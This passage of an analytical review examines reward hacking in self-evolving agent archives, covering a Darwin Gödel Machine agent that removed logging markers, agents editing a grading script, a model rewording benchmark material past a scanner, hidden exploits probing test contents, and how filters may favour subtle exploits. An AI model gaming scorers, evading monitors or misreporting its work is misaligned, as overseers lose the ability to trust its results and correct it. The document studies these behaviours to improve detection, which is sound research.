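Sakana AI makes the problem sound more common than the paper does. The company says the DGM found real fixes in many cases but removed the markers "in some cases", against explicit instructions. The paper documents one such edit, which produced node 114.

The two accounts are compatible. The remark about visible checking functions implies that the team saw gaming more than once, and some of those edits may also have removed the markers. But the company doesn't identify the other cases or say how many there were, so readers can't tell whether they were independent. Three agents that each removed the markers independently would be much stronger evidence that the models readily make this edit than three that inherited it from one ancestor. Node 114 was probably not such an ancestor, because of its perfect score.

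The paper also doesn't report, even for the 150-iteration run, how many edits touched the logging code or how many of those left the markers intact. One removal among dozens of such edits would look like an occasional slip, but one among only two or three would be more worrying.

### How the team caught the edit

Sakana AI argues that the case also shows a strength of the system, because the recorded lineage let the team catch the edit quickly. It adds that researchers still need to find ways to stop a model from attempting such cheating.

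The record made the edit easier to detect. The edit is short, its comment describes what it replaces, and only one earlier modification separates it from the original agent. Comparing node 114 with its parent shows that the markers are gone. If the same change had happened inside a model's weights during training, there would have been no readable line of code to point to.

But the record only helps if someone reads it, and the scorer's output showed complete success, with no sign of a problem. Neither account explains why the team inspected node 114, though a sudden perfect score after two modifications is an obvious possible reason. People could also read every edit in a run of 150 agents if they had to. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to understand, which would make this kind of review much harder.

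A less successful version of the trick would have been harder to notice, even in this run. If an edit had removed the markers from only some of the logging code and raised the agent's score from 0.33 to 0.67, the change would have looked like ordinary progress, and the agent could have become a parent.

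## How searches over agent designs learned the test instead of the task

Node 114 got its perfect score by defeating a check. An agent can also earn a high score fairly with methods that work only on the tasks in the search set, so that the score overstates its ability. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the other, though some papers call both reward hacking.

### Overfitting and gaming

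An overfitted agent does solve the search tasks, but with methods that fail on other tasks. Suppose every bug in a search set happens to be in code that handles dates. An agent instructed to check the date code first will fix more of these bugs, and its fixes will be correct, but the same instruction will waste time on a project whose bugs are elsewhere.

A gaming agent, such as node 114, doesn't deserve its score even on the search tasks.

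Researchers can tell overfitting from gaming by changing either the tasks or the grading. Held-out tasks usually expose overfitting but may miss gaming. Regrading the original tasks by a better method, such as having an expert read the code, usually exposes gaming, but an overfitted agent still passes.

Storing the finished answer to a task in the scaffold is gaming, because the scorer was meant to measure problem-solving and the agent did none. This case is harder to classify because the answer is correct, so an expert who saw only the answer would accept it. If the scaffold stores only a guess about where the bug is, that is closer to overfitting, because the agent still has to write the fix.

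### A fixed designer and an editable one

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) built ADAS to automate agent design. Its meta-agent, a language model with fixed instructions, reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores and writes a new agent as code. ADAS scores the new agent on a benchmark and adds it to the archive for the next round. Because the designs are code, the meta-agent can change an agent's whole workflow as well as its prompts.

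The meta-agent can borrow from any design it has read, so a trick could spread without passing from parent to child. That would make the trick harder to trace than in the DGM, where each agent is an edited copy of one parent.

The meta agent never improves as it designs more agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues removed this limit by putting the meta agent in the same editable program as the task agent. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left.

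The team evolved these programs for 100 iterations on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that tell a simulated four-legged robot during training how well it is doing. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
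| Fixed meta agent, as in ADAS | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The first agent scored 0.0 because it didn't answer in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say that this score doesn't measure the model's ability to judge papers. About half of the papers had been accepted, judging by accuracy figures that one evolved agent stored in its notes, so an agent that learned the format and then accepted everything would score about 0.5. The rise from 0.5 to 0.71 is better evidence of improvement, and the final score is higher than the 0.63 of a reviewer designed by people. The advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either job.

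There is better evidence that the meta agents improved. The team froze meta agents that had evolved on these two jobs and had them design graders for olympiad mathematics, which was a new job for them. After 50 iterations, the best graders had a median score of 0.630. Moving only the evolved meta agent to the new job gave 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had developed general methods, such as recording scores and noting which changes had failed. But when the team let the whole program evolve for 200 iterations, runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610 and runs that began with an evolved agent reached 0.640, which was not a significant difference.

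*Hyperagents* has better protection against overfitting than the DGM, whose diagnosing model read the private tests that later scored the child agent. For paper review and mathematics, the meta agent works from results on one set of 100 tasks, a second set determines which agents become parents, and a third gives the final score. For the robot task, the goal also changes. Agents write reward functions for walking forward during evolution, but in the final test they must write one that gets the robot's body as high as possible, so a formula that happened to suit walking would be of little use.

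One of the stored notes suggests some overfitting. After an edit had made the agent accept 94% of papers, it planned a new prompt that would reject borderline papers, with a target of rejecting 55–65% overall. That target suits a collection in which half of the papers had been accepted. The conferences themselves accept about a third of submissions or fewer, so the same reviewer would probably be too lenient there. Testing on the held-out papers wouldn't reveal this because they come from the same collection.

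To prevent gaming, Zhang and colleagues kept the scorer, the task data and, in the main experiments, parent selection out of the agents' reach. They acknowledge that hiding the final test doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores used during the search. In preliminary experiments, they also explored automatic changes to parent selection. An agent that could edit the selection rule for its own run might leave more descendants without scoring any higher.

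### Putting security into the score

An obvious response to unsafe shortcuts is to make safety part of the score. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tried this with secure programming in *Harmony Harness*. Their main benchmark, SecRepoBench, removes a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and has the agent write a replacement. The functionality score is the share of tasks on which the result passes the project's tests. The security score is the share on which the result withstands a known input that triggers the original vulnerability. A combined score counts the tasks that pass both checks.

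The team used 30 tasks for the search and held back 60. Half of the held-out tasks involved crash types that were also in the search set, and the other half involved new types. The agent couldn't see the exploit while it worked.

Yu and colleagues compared their own system with the DGM and with Meta-Harness, a system that repeatedly summarises an agent's results and rewrites the whole scaffold. All started from the same agent:

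| What the search rewarded | Security, search tasks | Security, new crash types | Functionality, new crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unevolved agent) | 56.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% |
| Functionality only (Meta-Harness) | 60.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Security only (Meta-Harness) | 70.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Both (Meta-Harness) | 73.3% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Both, merged into one number (DGM) | 76.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
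| Both, kept separate (Harmony Harness) | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

Each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, so many of these differences amount to one or two tasks. The paper presents the percentages as averages over three runs, yet nearly all of them match a whole number of tasks out of 30, which would rarely happen with such averages. The smaller differences are therefore weak evidence.

Rewarding security raised security on the search tasks every time, but on new crash types Meta-Harness and the DGM kept at most one task's worth of that gain, while Harmony Harness kept six. Rewarding security alone also reduced functionality somewhat. The drop was clearer on a second benchmark, BaxBench, which asks for complete web applications. Functionality on its search tasks fell from 60.7% to 50.0%.

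Harmony Harness keeps several agents at once, each the best found for a different balance between the two goals. A child replaces one of them if it has a smaller shortfall *g*:

*g* = max( *λ*₁ × (*z*₁ − *f*₁), *λ*₂ × (*z*₂ − *f*₂) )

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the child's functionality and security scores, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the best scores any agent has reached so far, and the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ add up to 1. Suppose the best scores are both 80 and the weights are equal. An agent with 80 for functionality and 50 for security has an average of 65 and a shortfall of 15. An agent with 64 for both has a lower average, 64, but a shortfall of only 8, so it wins. The rule makes it hard for an agent to make up for low security with high functionality.

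Replacing this rule with a weighted average, with the rest of the system unchanged, lowered security on the search tasks from 93.3% to 73.3%. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for held-out tasks, so it's unclear how much the rule helped there. Other parts of the system clearly helped. For example, planning a separate workflow for each task raised the combined score on the held-out tasks from 58.3% to 76.7%.

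### Bug types written into the agents

The DGM's result has a fairly clear explanation. When Yu and colleagues ran its released code with their own benchmarks and graders, they "repeatedly" found children with facts about the search tasks written into their scaffolds. One child handled every repair as if the bug were a read past the end of a buffer while decoding UTF-8 text. Another had a ladder of fixes, named `_OOW_LADDER`, that treated every bug as a write outside the buffer. A third was written for a particular off-by-one error in allocating memory for text.

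Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to accept the child. If the team kept the DGM's original diagnosis prompt, the prompt's warning against project-specific edits wasn't enough to prevent these assumptions.

The best DGM agent's combined score on the search tasks was 60.0%, up from 46.7%. It solved 26 of the 60 held-out tasks, as many as the unevolved agent did. Its security score didn't rise even on held-out tasks with types of crash that had appeared in the search set, so the agent seems to have fitted the particular bugs in that set more than the general types. Some of the gain that didn't carry over to the held-out tasks was probably luck.

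Yu and colleagues call this the soft form of reward hacking, but it is overfitting by the distinction above. The agents still had to write working repairs, and Yu and colleagues don't suggest that the repairs that passed were bad. They also don't report how many children had such assumptions, or in how many separate runs, and those counts matter for deciding whether selection favoured the assumptions.

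The team did not see this pattern in Harmony Harness and credits its absence to an operation called `generalize`. The operation looks for code that depends on one benchmark and either rewrites it or moves it to a folder that loads only for that benchmark. This explanation is plausible, but the test of the operation used only six tasks, and the gain in each comparison was a single task.

Overfitting can also leave an agent worse than it was at the start. Another search in the paper, which maximised the score on the search set, produced an agent that scored a combined 35.0% on the held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the unevolved agent.

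### A perfect score for insecure code

*Harmony Harness* reports in an appendix that one variant of the system scored 100% for functionality, security and the two combined on the 30 search tasks. The unevolved agent had scored 46.7% combined on the same tasks. When the team inspected the winning agent's logs, it found that the code was not secure.

The agent had not tampered with the grader, because all the team's protections were in place. The tests and exploits really ran, and the exploits failed. But each exploit is only one attack. If a program doesn't check the length of its input, a programmer can add the check, or can reject only inputs of the exact length the exploit uses. Both changes stop the exploit, but the second leaves the program open to an input one byte longer. Yu and colleagues don't describe the code this variant wrote, so it may have failed in some other way.

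Unlike the team's usual setup, the variant showed the proposer the grader's raw error output and accepted any child whose functionality score didn't fall. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on a score from the same tasks that the proposer was trying to pass.

The error output may have mattered more than the rule, which didn't require any improvement in security and so can't by itself explain why security reached 100%. A proposer that could read how each exploit had crashed the program could write code to prevent those particular crashes. The team made both changes together, so running the variant with each change alone would help separate their effects.

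The paper gives no figure for the held-out result, only the statement that "the transferred security is nothing". The code gamed the test, since it was insecure on the tasks it passed. It was also fitted to those tasks, because a more general trick for defeating exploits would have worked on new ones too.

The scorer was also unusually good because it ran real attacks, whereas many benchmarks rely on a language model's assessment of the code. Yu and colleagues still conclude that no search-set score, including their own 93.3%, should count as evidence of safety. They base their claims on held-out tasks and other benchmarks.

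### Editing the grading script

Yu and colleagues also deliberately removed their protections. Without the isolated container and the automatic restoration of protected files, the agent went "straight for `evaluate.py`", the script that grades it, and the reported score was 100% on every measure. They call this the hard form of reward hacking, and it is clearly gaming. They don't say how many times they tried this or what instructions the agent had.

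Because the team set up the opportunity, this case is weaker evidence about ordinary development than node 114, but it is still relevant to other systems. According to Yu and colleagues, the Meta-Harness code does not protect the scoring files, so users have to add that protection. In their own system, the agent may rewrite its entire scaffold, but the outer program saves the scoring files before every edit and restores them afterwards.

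The edited script also shows why held-out tasks can't replace such protection. The team measures overfitting with a gap:

gap = (gain on search tasks) − (gain on held-out tasks)

The best DGM agent's combined score rose by 13.3 points on the search tasks and did not change on the held-out tasks, a gap of 13.3 points. If an altered script reported 100% on both sets, the gains over the unevolved agent would be 53.3 and 56.7 points, and the gap would be −3.3. By this measure, the altered script would look like an improvement that generalises perfectly.

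The same weakness affects a filter the team designed to catch overfitting before a child enters the population. A language model reads each edit and the stated reason for it, then estimates the risk that the edit fits only the search tasks. The team withholds the logs of failed tasks from the model, because it could use a real failure to justify almost any edit that addressed it.

To test the judge, the team planned to insert bad edits into real agents. One such edit blocks the parts of a program that the exploit can reach, which satisfies the security check without properly fixing the flaw. The team would keep the "overfit" label on subtle edits like this one only if they worked much less well on held-out tasks. If an edit worked equally well there, the team would relabel it or drop it from the test. The procedure could therefore discard the most reliable forms of gaming. The paper gives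 no detection rates for the judge.

### Searching for the answers

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, looked for gaming in a different setting. They gave nine language models the same job of improving the scaffold around another, fixed model. Each model had up to 20 rounds and could study results on 160 visible tasks in web search, office work and general computer use. The final score came from 448 held-out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by scaffolds that people had engineered for each type of task.

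Overfitting seems to have been milder here than in the DGM runs on SecRepoBench. For three of the weaker models, the final scaffolds scored between 42.6 and 45.9 on the visible tasks and between 38.7 and 39.4 on the held-out ones. The held-out scores were still at least nine points above the starting scaffold's. The larger number of visible tasks may have helped, because a guess that suits a few of 160 varied tasks raises the overall score less than one that suits a few of 30 similar ones.

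Gaming was a serious risk, because the models could read the expected answers to the visible tasks and use the web. Huang and colleagues prepared for three forms of it:

| Form of gaming | Safeguard | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passing protected answers into the scaffold, or interfering with the scoring | Separate sandboxes; the scaffold runs as a read-only copy with no access to answers | None described |
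| Finding a benchmark's answers on the web | A scanner checks retrieved text for known benchmark material; a confirmed match scores zero | None described |
| Hiding such material from the scanner by rewording or encoding it | An AI system reviews the full logs of every run | MiniMax M3 only |

The team observed only the evasion of its scanner and describes the other two forms of gaming as possibilities. That evasion makes gaming through the web more likely to have happened too, since a model has little reason to disguise benchmark material unless it has found some. All three forms count as gaming, even copying correct answers, because the tasks were meant to measure whether the agent could do the work.

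Evasion is harder to explain as an accident than node 114's edit. Every model's instructions prohibited concealing what the scaffold did, and rewording or encoding text to get past a scanner suggests some awareness of the scanner. But Huang and colleagues don't quote the logs, so readers can't rule out an accident. Several models added filters to their scaffolds to keep benchmark material out, as the rules required. A badly written filter might remove the recognisable labels from a page but let the answer through, and the AI reviewer could mistake this for concealment.

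The team scored the affected trials as zero, which left MiniMax M3 with a score of 41.4, fifth of the nine models. The team doesn't report how many trials were affected or what the score was before the correction, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Each model also ran only once in the main comparison, so the fact that the other eight showed no evasion is weak evidence that they wouldn't evade.

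## Whether selection or the language model produces the gaming

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang and colleagues tested nine language models on the same job and saw only MiniMax M3 evade the scanner, so gaming may depend on which model writes the edits. But an archive gives high-scoring agents more offspring, so gaming that raises scores could become common even if the model rarely produces it.

### The two explanations

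On the selection explanation, gaming builds up over generations. An edit occasionally inflates an agent's score, perhaps by accident. That agent then becomes a parent more often, its children inherit the edit, and later edits improve on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument, in which an exploit written into an agent's workflow passes to every descendant and the population converges over many generations on a "near-perfect" exploitation of the flaw. The argument doesn't require a dishonest model. If node 114's edit was careless tidying, a selection rule that let the node reproduce would have spread the edit as efficiently as a deliberate cheat.

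On the proposer explanation, the language model already tends to game scorers, and the search just calls it hundreds of times and keeps the highest scores. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. On coding tasks, the reward often comes from automatic tests much like an archive's scorer. A model that learned to game tests in training may do so again in a search, regardless of which parent agent it starts from. When Yu and colleagues removed their protections, the agent directly targeted the grading script, a strategy that takes little refinement over generations.

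Selection and the language model could both contribute to the gaming, and the best remedy depends on which contributes more. If the language model is mostly responsible, a more honest model or a better prompt should remove most of the gaming. If selection is mostly responsible, a more honest model only delays it, because one accidental trick is enough to start a lineage of gaming agents.

### Why one case can't decide

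Suppose every edit has a 2% chance of gaming the scorer and no agent inherits anything from its parent. The chance that at least one of 150 independent edits games the scorer is then 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number of cases is three. Even if the chance per edit were 0.2%, about a quarter of such runs would include at least one case.

Node 114 came from a run of 150 iterations, and only two edits separate it from the first agent. A language model that games once in fifty edits would explain it without selection. But that rate is an assumption, and node 114 isn't evidence against selection either, because selection can't act on a trick before it appears and node 114 probably couldn't reproduce afterwards.

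Yu and colleagues repeatedly found hardcoded assumptions in the DGM's children. These could have spread from a few ancestors, or the models could have written similar assumptions many times, so more cases alone can't show whether selection or the language model produces the gaming. To tell these apart, an investigator has to count how many offspring gaming agents and honest agents leave, and how often a child differs from its parent.

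### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a formula in 1970 that does this bookkeeping. Let *z* be 1 for an agent that games and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of *z* is the share of agents that game. Let *w* be the number of offspring an agent leaves, and *w̄* the average of *w*. Let *d* be the average *z* of an agent's offspring minus the agent's own *z*. Then:

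change in the share that games = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × *d*) / *w̄*

The first term measures selection, because its covariance is positive when gaming agents have more children than honest ones. The second term measures transmission, which is the average change in gaming from parent to child, with each parent counted once per child. Transmission is biased towards gaming if honest parents have gaming children more often than gaming parents have honest children.

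Suppose 10 of 100 agents game the scorer. Each gaming agent leaves three offspring and each honest agent leaves one, making 120 offspring. If every child resembled its parent, 30 of the 120 would game. That is 25%, a rise of 15 percentage points, all from selection. Now suppose that 5% of the honest agents' offspring start gaming because of what the language model wrote, and that no gaming agent's offspring stop. This adds 4.5 agents, or 3.75 points, and brings the share that games to 28.75%.

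In a neutral control, the program draws parents without regard to score, so gaming and honest agents leave equal numbers of offspring on average. The share still rises, because 5% of the honest majority's children start gaming. The rise is 4.5 points, slightly more than the 3.75 points from new gaming in the main run, where fewer of the children have honest parents. After one generation the control is already well behind, and the gap then grows quickly:

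| Generation | Share gaming, with selection | Share gaming, neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 28.75% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 22.8% |

The table also shows that gaming more than doubles in three generations of the control, where the score doesn't affect which agents reproduce. A rising share of gaming therefore proves little about selection without the control.

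A positive covariance doesn't show that the trick caused the extra offspring, because the trick may sit in an agent that scores well for other reasons, which biologists call hitchhiking. An investigator can check for this by removing the trick and measuring how much the agent's score falls. The split between selection and transmission can also mislead. Some systems show the model other high-scoring programs as well as the parent. If the model copies a trick from one of them, the copying falls under transmission in the equation, even though the program was shown only because of its score. A good neutral control would therefore ignore score when choosing both the parents and the other programs shown.

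### How often unevolved models game

In the example, the model's own tendency to game is the rate at which honest agents' children start gaming, which is 5%. Tests of models outside any archive give a rough idea of the real rate, because nothing reproduces in those tests and so there is no selection.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each job had an honest solution, but the workspace also contained shortcuts. In one log-searching task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. A program searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader and forging intermediate files. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

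The list includes both kinds of model that worked on the DGM's edits. OpenAI's o1, which planned them, had a rate of 6.8%, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote them, had 0.6%. If each of 150 edits had a 0.6% chance of gaming, the chance of at least one case would be 59%. At 6.8%, the expected number would be about ten. These figures are only a guide, because rewriting an agent differs from cleaning data and the low rates rest on very few cases. For DeepSeek-V3, which also had 0.6%, Thaman gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.6%. Across that range, the chance of at least one case in 150 edits runs from 14% to 98%.

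Every model took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the same jobs. The rate reached 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The available shortcuts hadn't changed, but a successful honest solution took about 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. Something similar may happen during a search. Once the easy improvements are gone, an honest gain takes more work and a trick becomes relatively attractive, so the proposer may game more often late in a run even without selection for gaming. A neutral control wouldn't fully correct for this, because its agents improve less and have more easy gains left.

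More recent models may game more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

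| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The bottom row is the worrying one for an archive, because a scorer that can't detect cheating counts it as success. Such a scorer would make the same model look more than twenty times as capable, and a search would choose parents based on that inflated score.

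Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the eight models in *Evo-Bench* for which Huang and colleagues reported no evasion. A model's rate of gaming evidently depends on the situation, and METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect it. In its 2025 tests of o3, METR found gaming in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the entire scoring function. o3 had no ancestors to inherit gaming from, but its results fit Zhang and colleagues' remark that gaming was more frequent when their agents could see the checking functions.

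The edit format also matters. According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small, targeted changes. In one case, the program caught the error triggered by a memory limit and kept running. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two different exploits, one of which involved code that was supposed to be off limits. The search tool's standard prompt asked for improvements but didn't mention the markers around the code that the model was allowed to change. Some of what looks like a tendency to cheat may therefore result from a prompt that leaves out the rules.

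The proposer's habits may come partly from another kind of selection, during the model's training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. Its exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Thaman cautions that the two models differ in their whole later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is the cause, attributing the gaming to the proposer places its origin in the model's training instead of the archive, but doesn't show that optimising for a score is harmless.

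### Whether gaming spreads once it appears

Archives can also provide evidence of what happens after a trick arises. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) argue in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and fill the population with its descendants. Their system, Vesper, keeps up to five programs on each of five "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange their best members. It draws the parent from the top fifth of the scores 70% of the time. On a full island, the top fifth is one program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of that island's new programs. Vesper would also regularly copy the exploit to neighbouring islands.

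To prevent this, a second agent reads each new program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps flagged programs out of the parent pool. The team tested the system by having it fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are close to 2.636. Without the filter, the stronger of two OpenAI models produced programs with scores above ten billion.

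With the filter, the stronger model had an average of 26 flagged programs out of 338 (7.8%), or 92 out of 568 (16.6%) when agents could consult the history of earlier attempts. The weaker model had none in about 375 programs. This is good evidence for the proposer explanation, because the search and the scorer were the same for both models. Flagged programs couldn't become parents, so none descended from another. The 7.8% and 16.6% therefore approximate how often the proposer starts gaming on its own, though each figure comes from only two runs, and some parents may have contained tricks that the filter missed.

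The experiment provides much less evidence about how exploits spread. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many programs used an exploit in the unfiltered runs, where one could have spread through the population. They write that the filter improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this. When agents couldn't consult the history, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the filter. When they could, it was 2.63110 with the filter and 2.63599 without. An exploit worth ten billion points evidently didn't stop the search from finding an excellent valid answer, although that answer may have come first or from another island.

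The best measurement of spread comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analysed 600 runs of 200 iterations each, across five tasks and three search methods, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the proposer. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The scorer accepted a program that scheduled only three of them and gave it five times the baseline score.

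Of the 120 runs on this task, three ended with such an exploit as their best program. In the worst of them, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. At a rate of three discoveries in 24,000 programs, independent edits would produce the exploit twice in the same run only about once in 3,000 runs, so nearly all of those 69 programs must have inherited it from earlier ones.

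Inheritance alone could also produce many copies of an exploit, without any advantage in reproduction. In an archive that keeps every program and draws parents at random, each new program descends from the exploit with a probability equal to the exploit family's current share, so on average that share stays where it began. If the exploit was the 20th program, its family would end with about 5% of the archive on average and would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a third. If it was the fifth program, the chance of reaching a third would be about 20%. Oved and colleagues write that the fivefold exploit appeared early but don't give the iteration. Selection is still a much more likely explanation for a share that large, because these methods favour high scorers and this program outscored every honest one.

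They also drew 8,000 programs independently, with no archive. Before they checked for exploits, evolution appeared to beat this sample fivefold on the scheduling task, so the sample apparently contained no program with the winning trick. This is only weak evidence that the trick needs evolution, because even if independent draws found it once per 8,000 programs on average, a sample of that size would miss it 37% of the time. The runs show fairly clearly that evolution multiplied copies of the trick, but not whether it made the discovery more likely.

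Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, made a more direct comparison of discovery. They built 72 simulated rule systems with known loopholes, such as airline ticket rules, and had a model propose strategies that would score well under the rules. With the model frozen and the number of attempts equal, they compared sampling in a single pass with a population search that combined and altered earlier strategies:

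| Rule systems | Loopholes found by one-pass sampling | Loopholes found by population search |
|---|---|---|
| Based on real regulations | 53.75% | 53.44% |
| Invented | 44.15% | 52.39% |
| Invented, moved to fictional worlds | 60.60% | 59.49% |

Population search had a clear lead in only one of the three sets. On the real regulations it was quicker, but sampling caught up. Population search's first strategy covered an average of 43.44% of a rule system's known loopholes, compared with 33.75% for sampling's first strategy. The model could apparently find most of these loopholes without building on earlier attempts. These figures count a loophole as found if it turned up once, so they don't show whether the loophole would become dominant in a population.

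Whether selection helps to find a trick probably depends on how many steps the trick takes. Studies of honest performance have mixed results that fit this idea. With the same spending on computation, Oved and colleagues found that evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports similar results for mathematical bounds. But in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where each design combines choices about what a learning agent observes and what earns it reward, independent samples succeeded 2.1% of the time on one task, while the best evolved design succeeded 97% of the time. Placing three transactions and stopping is simple enough to fit in one edit. Selection would probably help far more with an exploit made of several parts, none of them obvious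 alone.

### Filters and the gaming they miss

A filter like Vesper's might favour the exploits it can't detect. Suppose a population contains eight crude exploits and two subtle ones, and the filter catches 90% of the crude ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. On average, 0.8 crude and 1.6 subtle exploits remain. The filter has removed about three quarters of the exploits, but subtle ones make up two thirds of those left, up from a fifth.

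The subtle exploits may also increase in absolute numbers over the following generations. On one of Vesper's islands, a program with a score of ten billion would rank first and produce most of the offspring. If the filter removes it, a program that raised its score from 2.60 to 2.70 by cheating could take its place.

Most of the evidence that gaming adapts to countermeasures comes from training, where the model itself changes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with a test program that had three known weaknesses. When they blocked some of these weaknesses, the model shifted to exploiting the others. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment with reinforcement learning, adding a new rule after each successful exploit. Later strategies often used the same mechanism, reworded to comply better with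 the new rules. For this reason, METR warns that punishing the gaming a monitor detects gives a model an incentive to game in ways the monitor misses.

A frozen model can't learn from being flagged, so in Vesper the effect would have to come entirely from which programs survive. In Liu and colleagues' closest equivalent, a frozen model that saw the growing list of new rules found 42.81% of the loopholes in the real regulations, fewer than one-pass sampling did. This result doesn't suggest that blocking exploits makes a frozen model better at finding others, but it counts only loopholes that regulators had already noticed.

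Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how many exploits their filter missed. It may have missed some, because the weaker model did the checking in every condition, including on the stronger model's programs. The best filtered scores are close to the best known answers, so no large exploit produced them, but a small one, such as letting circles overlap by a tiny amount, would be harder to rule out. To test whether filtering selects for exploits that the filter misses, the team could have people check samples of accepted programs from early and late in filtered and unfiltered runs. If it does, undetected gaming should become more common over time in the filtered runs, and increase faster than in the unfiltered ones.

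Repairing the scorer avoids much of the problem, because once a loophole is closed, neither crude nor subtle attempts to exploit it raise the score. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted access to leftover data and checked intermediate steps, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of honest success almost did not change. However, those models had no chance to evolve ways around the new defences.

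### What would show selection

The most direct sign that selection produces the gaming would be a rise in gaming above the neutral control. The control would need the same first agent, proposer, instructions and number of edits, with only the influence of the score removed. Both versions would need many runs, because in a small archive one parent can make a trick common by chance, and only the spread among the control runs can show how often that happens.

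A trick built over several edits, each dependent on the one before, would be stronger evidence that selection had created something the proposer rarely writes. Suppose an exploit needs three particular edits in order, each with a 2% chance. Three successive edits would produce it by luck about eight times in a million. If each partial version raises the score and the search keeps building on it, each step takes 50 edits on average, for a total of 150. Node 114 came from only two edits, and nothing in the paper indicates that its trick needed the first.

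A capable model might still write all three parts at once, so an investigator would have to check what the proposer does without the intermediate steps. Lenski's group ran a similar test on its bacteria. After one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, the researchers thawed its ancestors and let them evolve again. Only ancestors from later generations evolved the ability, which indicated that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve. The equivalent test for an agent archive is to ask the same proposer for many edits of the first agent and many of a late ancestor, then compare how often the finished exploit appears.

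Recurrence in independent runs would guard against a single odd run. The rise in gaming above the control has to recur, because a trick that merely turns up often may be one the model produces easily. In another of Oved and colleagues' tasks, scheduling requests to a language model, 22 of 120 runs ended with a best program that answered about 2% of the requests. This happened too often to be a fluke, but either selection or the language model could account for it.

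Oved and colleagues' existing logs could help show whether selection or the language model produced the scheduling exploit, because they contain the programs from the three runs that the exploit took over. If the first exploit in each run came straight after programs that placed all 300 transactions, the model produced it in one step and selection only spread it. If the programs before it dropped a few transactions, then a few dozen, and scored higher each time, selection also helped build the exploit.

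## What is inherited, and whether it counts as misalignment

The scheduling exploit could take over a run because each program passed its code to the next. But some of the bad behaviour in agent archives doesn't come from inherited code, and selection can only spread what children inherit. An investigator therefore has to find out whether a misaligned trait comes from inherited code before asking whether the archive has evolved it.

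### Output, scaffold and weights

A trait can sit in the output program, in the scaffold or in the model's weights (its parameters).

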